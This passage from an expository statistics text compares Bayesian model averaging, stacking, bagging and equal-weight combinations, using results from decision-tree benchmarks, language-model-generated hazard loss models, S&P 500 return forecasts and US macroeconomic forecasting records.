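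Concentration doesn't explain BMA's worst result, an accuracy of 31.2% on the yeast proteins. With all its weight on one tree, BMA should have scored about as well as the single tree in the comparison, which scored 56%. A program that always predicted the most common class would score 31.2% on these data. One possible cause is numerical underflow, because a classifier that is wrong on 30% of about 1,340 training cases has a likelihood of around $e^{-816}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. BMA's second-worst result relative to bagging was on a data set of similar size that was also hard to classify.

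Other differences seem too large to come from the weights alone. In the first version of Monteith and colleagues' Bayesian combination, no tree can have more than three times the weight of another. But on a data set about cars, it classified 84% of cases correctly, while an equal vote of what should be the same trees got 70%. A single tree got 81%, so the programs may have pruned or trained the trees differently.

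The Bayesian combination was more accurate than BMA on 33 of the 50 data sets, less accurate on 12 and tied on five. It was also significantly better than a single tree. A second version, which drew the weights at random from a Dirichlet distribution and moved that distribution towards the best draws, raised the average accuracy from 83.93% to 84.02%. This second version's improvement over bagging was at the threshold of significance.

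Monteith and colleagues also built an artificial task to suit BMA, in which one component of a neural network could reproduce the true function exactly. BMA had an error of 0.006, compared with 0.071 for an equal average. On three small real data sets with the same kind of network, the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.001. These results fit the theory that concentration helps when one model is right, but they show that it can make almost no difference when no model is.

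### Models written by a language model

BMA can concentrate after very few observations if the candidate models differ enough. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that uses a language model to generate candidate statistical models from a description of a problem, then fits each one and averages them with BMA. Bhide and colleagues expected the list of candidates to be M-open, since nothing ensures that a language model will include the true process.

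They had the language model Qwen2.5 Coder write 250 programs for each of three tasks: predicting the expected annual losses of counties in the United States from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. They removed duplicates and programs that did not run, fitted the rest to 20 counties and tested them on ten others. Their weights maximise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_k w_k\, p(y_i \mid y_{-i}, M_k) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(w^{\mathrm{BMA}}, w),$$

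where the first term is the usual objective of stacking and the second pulls the weights towards those of BMA. They chose λ on separate validation data. Because the leave-one-out densities were too hard to compute for these models, they replaced each with a lower bound.

| Hazard | Largest BMA weight | Stacking weights | Held-out log loss, BMA | Held-out log loss, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
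| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238, 0.003 | 5.983 | 5.999 |
| Inland flood | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | 370.340 | 370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | 177.922 | 177.897 |

BMA put almost all its weight on one program in every task, while stacking used two or three, but their held-out losses were nearly the same. For hurricanes, stacking gave almost no weight to the program BMA chose, and stacking's loss was only 0.016 higher.

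For floods, the losses are equal to three decimals even though stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second program. The simplest explanation is that the two programs make nearly identical forecasts. BMA could still give one of them almost all the weight if the other has a much vaguer prior. That concentration would not make the predictions worse, since mixing two identical forecasts gives the same forecast.

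The losses for floods and wildfires are also extremely high. Even if 370 is the total for all ten counties, the average is still 37 nats per county, so both rules gave some outcomes almost no probability. Changing the weights can't fix this if every program with substantial weight fails on the same counties. Ten test counties per task are also too few to detect a moderate advantage for either rule. Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking better represents uncertainty about the model, but the experiment does not test whether stacking's less concentrated weights are better calibrated.

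### Daily stock returns

Economic records are long enough for weights to settle, and researchers can use them to test forecasts in the order a forecaster would have made them. Geweke and Amisano used six models to predict the daily return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 15 December 1976 to 16 December 2005. This gave them 7,324 forecasts. They fitted each model to the previous 1,250 trading days, about five years.

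The simplest model assumes that returns come from one normal distribution with constant variance. GARCH lets the variance depend on its recent level and on recent returns. EGARCH also lets negative and positive returns affect the variance differently, and t-GARCH replaces the normal distribution with one that makes extreme returns more likely. In the stochastic volatility model, the variance follows its own random path. The last model switches between hidden states, each with its own distribution of returns.

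| Model | Total log loss, in nats | Weight in the best fixed combination |
|---|---|---|
| Constant normal | 10,570.80 | 0 |
| GARCH | 9,574.41 | 0 |
| EGARCH | 9,549.41 | 0.319 |
| t-GARCH | 9,317.50 | 0.417 |
| Stochastic volatility | 9,460.93 | 0 |
| Hidden states | 9,336.60 | 0.264 |

The best fixed combination, which can be found only in hindsight, had a total loss of 9,264.83 nats, 53 less than t-GARCH. Choosing the weights each day using only earlier forecasts gave a loss of 9,267.82 nats. Estimating the weights therefore added only 3 nats to the loss over 29 years, well below the worst-case bound of about 23 nats for learning six weights with Cover's universal portfolio.

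Geweke and Amisano did not report a loss for BMA, but the regret identity for Bayes' rule gives the loss of exponential weights on these forecasts. With equal prior weights and a learning rate of 1, that loss exceeds t-GARCH's by the logarithm of six times t-GARCH's final weight. Since t-GARCH finished 19 nats ahead of its nearest competitor, its final weight would be almost exactly 1 and the total loss would be 9,319.29. The combination with weights chosen each day had a loss 51 nats lower. This raises the average density given to each day's actual return by only about 0.7%, so the total difference is large mainly because the record is long.

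A model's own loss did not predict how much it helped the combination. The stochastic volatility model was 88 nats better than EGARCH, but it got no weight when paired with t-GARCH, while EGARCH got 32%. EGARCH probably helped because, unlike t-GARCH, it treats falls and rises differently. Leaving the hidden-state model out of the full list raised the combination's loss by 31 nats, leaving out EGARCH raised it by 19, and leaving out t-GARCH, which had the largest weight, raised it by only 16.

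Equal weights on the three useful models had a loss of 9,265.62, slightly lower than the loss from weights estimated each day. But Geweke and Amisano picked those three models after seeing the whole record. A forecaster who put equal weights on all the models from the start would have given half the weight to models that the best combination excluded, so her result could have been much worse.

### Forty-six years of the United States economy

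Equal weights had a fairer test in macroeconomics, where the forecaster used every model on the list. In *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models*, Amisano and Geweke (2012) compared a factor model, a theory-based model and a regression model, as in their shorter study. The models jointly predicted seven quarterly series: the growth rates of real consumption, investment, income and wages, plus hours worked, inflation and the Federal funds rate.

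Their record has 184 one-quarter-ahead forecasts, from the first quarter of 1966 to the last quarter of 2011. The data for fitting the models go back to 1951. The table gives total log losses in nats. BMA and the estimated weights restart from equal weights at the start of each subperiod, so their subperiod losses do not add up to those in the first column.

| | 1966–2011 | 1966–1984 | 1985–2007 | 2008–2011 |
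|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor model | 1,083.86 | 540.66 | 437.97 | 105.23 |
| Theory-based model | 1,097.03 | 559.74 | 436.55 | 100.75 |
| Regression model | 1,122.43 | 609.05 | 410.87 | 102.50 |
| BMA | 1,084.96 | 541.75 | 411.97 | 101.68 |
| Weights estimated each quarter | 1,043.41 | 529.97 | 407.58 | 104.73 |
| Equal weights | 1,036.72 | 526.06 | 411.36 | 99.30 |
| Best fixed weights, in hindsight | 1,036.58 | 523.66 | 402.62 | 99.11 |

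Over the full record, BMA did 1.10 nats worse than the factor model. This gap is ln 3, the regret of Bayes' rule when one of three models with equal prior weights ends up with all the weight. Weights that minimised the combination's past loss did 42 nats better than BMA, and equal weights did 48 nats better. Over the 184 quarters, the geometric mean of the density given to the actual outcomes was about 30% higher with equal weights than with BMA.

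These figures come from the April 2012 draft. The published version, Amisano and Geweke's *Prediction Using Several Macroeconomic Models* (2017), also recommends an equally weighted combination. The forecasts use only data from earlier quarters, but in the revised form available in February 2012 rather than the form forecasters had at the time. Amisano and Geweke doubt that this affects their main findings.

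They also tested whether any of the models could be true. If a model is correct, the outcomes should fall evenly across the percentiles of its forecasts, without long runs on one side. All three models failed this test badly, especially for the Federal funds rate, whose large movements in the 1970s and early 1980s often fell outside the models' 99% intervals. The test statistics for that series ranged from 979 to 4,179, whereas those for a correct model would average about 8. These results are direct evidence for the M-open assumption that none of the models is true.

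The regression model shows that a large posterior probability can be a poor guide to the value of mixing. Amisano and Geweke fitted two versions of the model, one using growth rates for four of the series and the other using their levels. The growth-rate version was ahead by 24 nats, or odds of more than 10 billion to one. Yet the best fixed combination, with 38% of the weight on the levels version, had a loss almost 20 nats lower than the growth-rate version alone.

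The method of forecasting with each model mattered as much as the method of weighting the models. Economists often forecast using only the most probable value of each parameter, as if it were certain. Averaging over the whole posterior instead reduced the loss by 51 nats for the factor model, 31 for the theory-based model and 143 for the regression model, or 75 on average. Combining the models with equal weights reduced the loss by another 64 nats relative to the average model. Over the full record, Bayesian averaging worked well across the parameters within a model but not across the three models.

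### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Equal weights often outperform estimated ones, even though they are rarely the best possible weights. Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*. Clemen reported it in 1989 after surveying a large literature on point forecasts, and Stock and Watson later found that simple averages and medians did best among many ways of forecasting American economic series. The macroeconomic record above is an example with density forecasts.

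Estimated weights predicted worse than equal weights partly because of estimation error. In the macroeconomic record, the best fixed weights in hindsight were 0.318 on the factor model, 0.304 on the theory-based model and 0.378 on the regression model. Equal weights were close to these and scored only 0.14 nats lower over 46 years. The estimated weights scored 6.8 nats lower than the best fixed weights, about what theory suggests for learning two free weights from 184 observations.

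Equal weights can also predict better than estimated weights when the best weights are less equal. In the example of the two normal forecasters, where the best weights are 0.618 and 0.382, equal weights add only about 0.005 nats to the loss and keep more than nine tenths of the gain from mixing. Estimating the weight from n observations adds about 1/(2n) nats, so the estimated weight predicts better on average only after about 100 observations, or 25 years of quarterly data.

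The loss changes so little near the best weights because the first bit of weight on a useful model matters most. A shorter study by Geweke and Amisano gives an example with two models of a single series. The better model predicts well most of the time but gives almost no probability to a group of outcomes that occurs about 5% of the time. The other model covers those outcomes but is much worse overall. Over 100 observations, the expected loss is 269 nats for the better model and 308 for the other. A combination with only 9% of the weight on the worse model has an expected loss of 230, close to the 225 of the true distribution. BMA would give the worse model a weight of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$, too little to protect against the outcomes the better model misses.

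With equal weights on three models, the combined density each quarter is at least a third of the density from whichever model did best. The combination's log score is therefore never more than ln 3, or 1.10 nats, below that model's, while a single model's score can fall short by any amount. In the macroeconomic record, the models differed most in the quarters that all of them predicted badly. The factor model usually did best in those quarters, but the theory-based model did best in the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis. A forecaster using equal weights didn't have to know in advance which model would do best in the next crisis.

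Another reason, according to Amisano and Geweke, is that all three models had already proved useful to forecasters, so the bad models had in effect been removed before the comparison began. Equal weights are much riskier when the models haven't been screened this way. If a forecaster adds a fourth model that gives practically no probability to what happens, each useful model's weight drops from 1/3 to 1/4. This adds ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats, to the loss each quarter. Over 184 quarters, that would be 53 nats, more than the advantage of equal weights over BMA. Estimating the weights would soon remove such a model.

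Equal votes have a more basic justification in bagging, because the analyst trains every tree by the same procedure on a random sample from the same data and has no reason beforehand to trust one tree more than another. The six stock-return models are not interchangeable in this way, and with thousands of forecasts the estimated weights excluded three of them with little loss of predictive accuracy.

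In the macroeconomic data, estimated weights beat equal weights by 3.8 nats from 1985 to 2007. The economy was unusually calm in those years, and the regression model was clearly the best of the three. Equal weights gave it only a third of the total and did slightly worse than the regression model alone. From 2008 to 2011, when only 16 quarters were available for estimation, the estimated weights did 5.4 nats worse than equal weights and 3.1 nats worse than BMA.

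### Mixing models or changing models

Equal weights can beat BMA because the models' errors offset each other, or because the best model changes and BMA's weights adjust slowly. Totals for the full record combine these two advantages, but totals for subperiods help separate them.

By the end of 1984 the factor model was 19 nats ahead of the theory-based model and 68 ahead of the regression model. BMA's weight therefore stayed on the factor model from 1985 to 2007, and BMA lost about 438 nats over that period, compared with 411 for equal weights. This 27-nat difference is more than half of BMA's total disadvantage. If BMA had restarted with equal prior weights in 1985, it would have lost 412 nats over the same period, only 0.6 more than equal weights.

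Restarting BMA in both 1985 and 2008 would have reduced its total loss from 1,085 nats to 1,055, removing about three fifths of the advantage of equal weights. A forecaster could not have known these dates, but discounting old losses or using Fixed Share might have given some of the same benefit. Most of the remaining 19-nat advantage comes from 1966 to 1984, when equal weights beat every single model by at least 14 nats.

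An unstable economy thus favours any rule that keeps several models in use, even if that rule does not estimate the best mixture. In the stock-return data, the weight on EGARCH was still rising late in the period at the expense of t-GARCH, so part of the combination's gain may likewise reflect changes in which model was best. A rule that switches between models would have helped to separate this effect from the benefit of mixing itself, but Geweke and Amisano did not include one.

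Each of these records also covers only one course of events. The 184 quarters contain only a few recessions, and the regression model did worse than equal weights entirely because of the 50 quarters that were hardest for the models to predict. A different sequence of crises could have changed the ranking of the models and the best weights. The stock-return study is not independent confirmation, because it covers the same country during many of the same years.

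Mixing three models that differ greatly in structure can also improve predictions more than mixing several versions of one model. Amisano and Geweke found that adding the second version of the regression model improved the combinations only slightly. The benchmark studies used different lists of models, and Monteith and colleagues measured accuracy rather than log loss, so averaging their results with the others would not give a typical gain.

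Researchers also tend to test rules they proposed themselves. Vassend's rule and the Bayesian combination of Monteith and colleagues each had the best average in the paper that proposed it. The macroeconomic result is more convincing in this respect because Geweke and Amisano, who had developed the theory of optimal pools, reported that equal weights did better over the full record.
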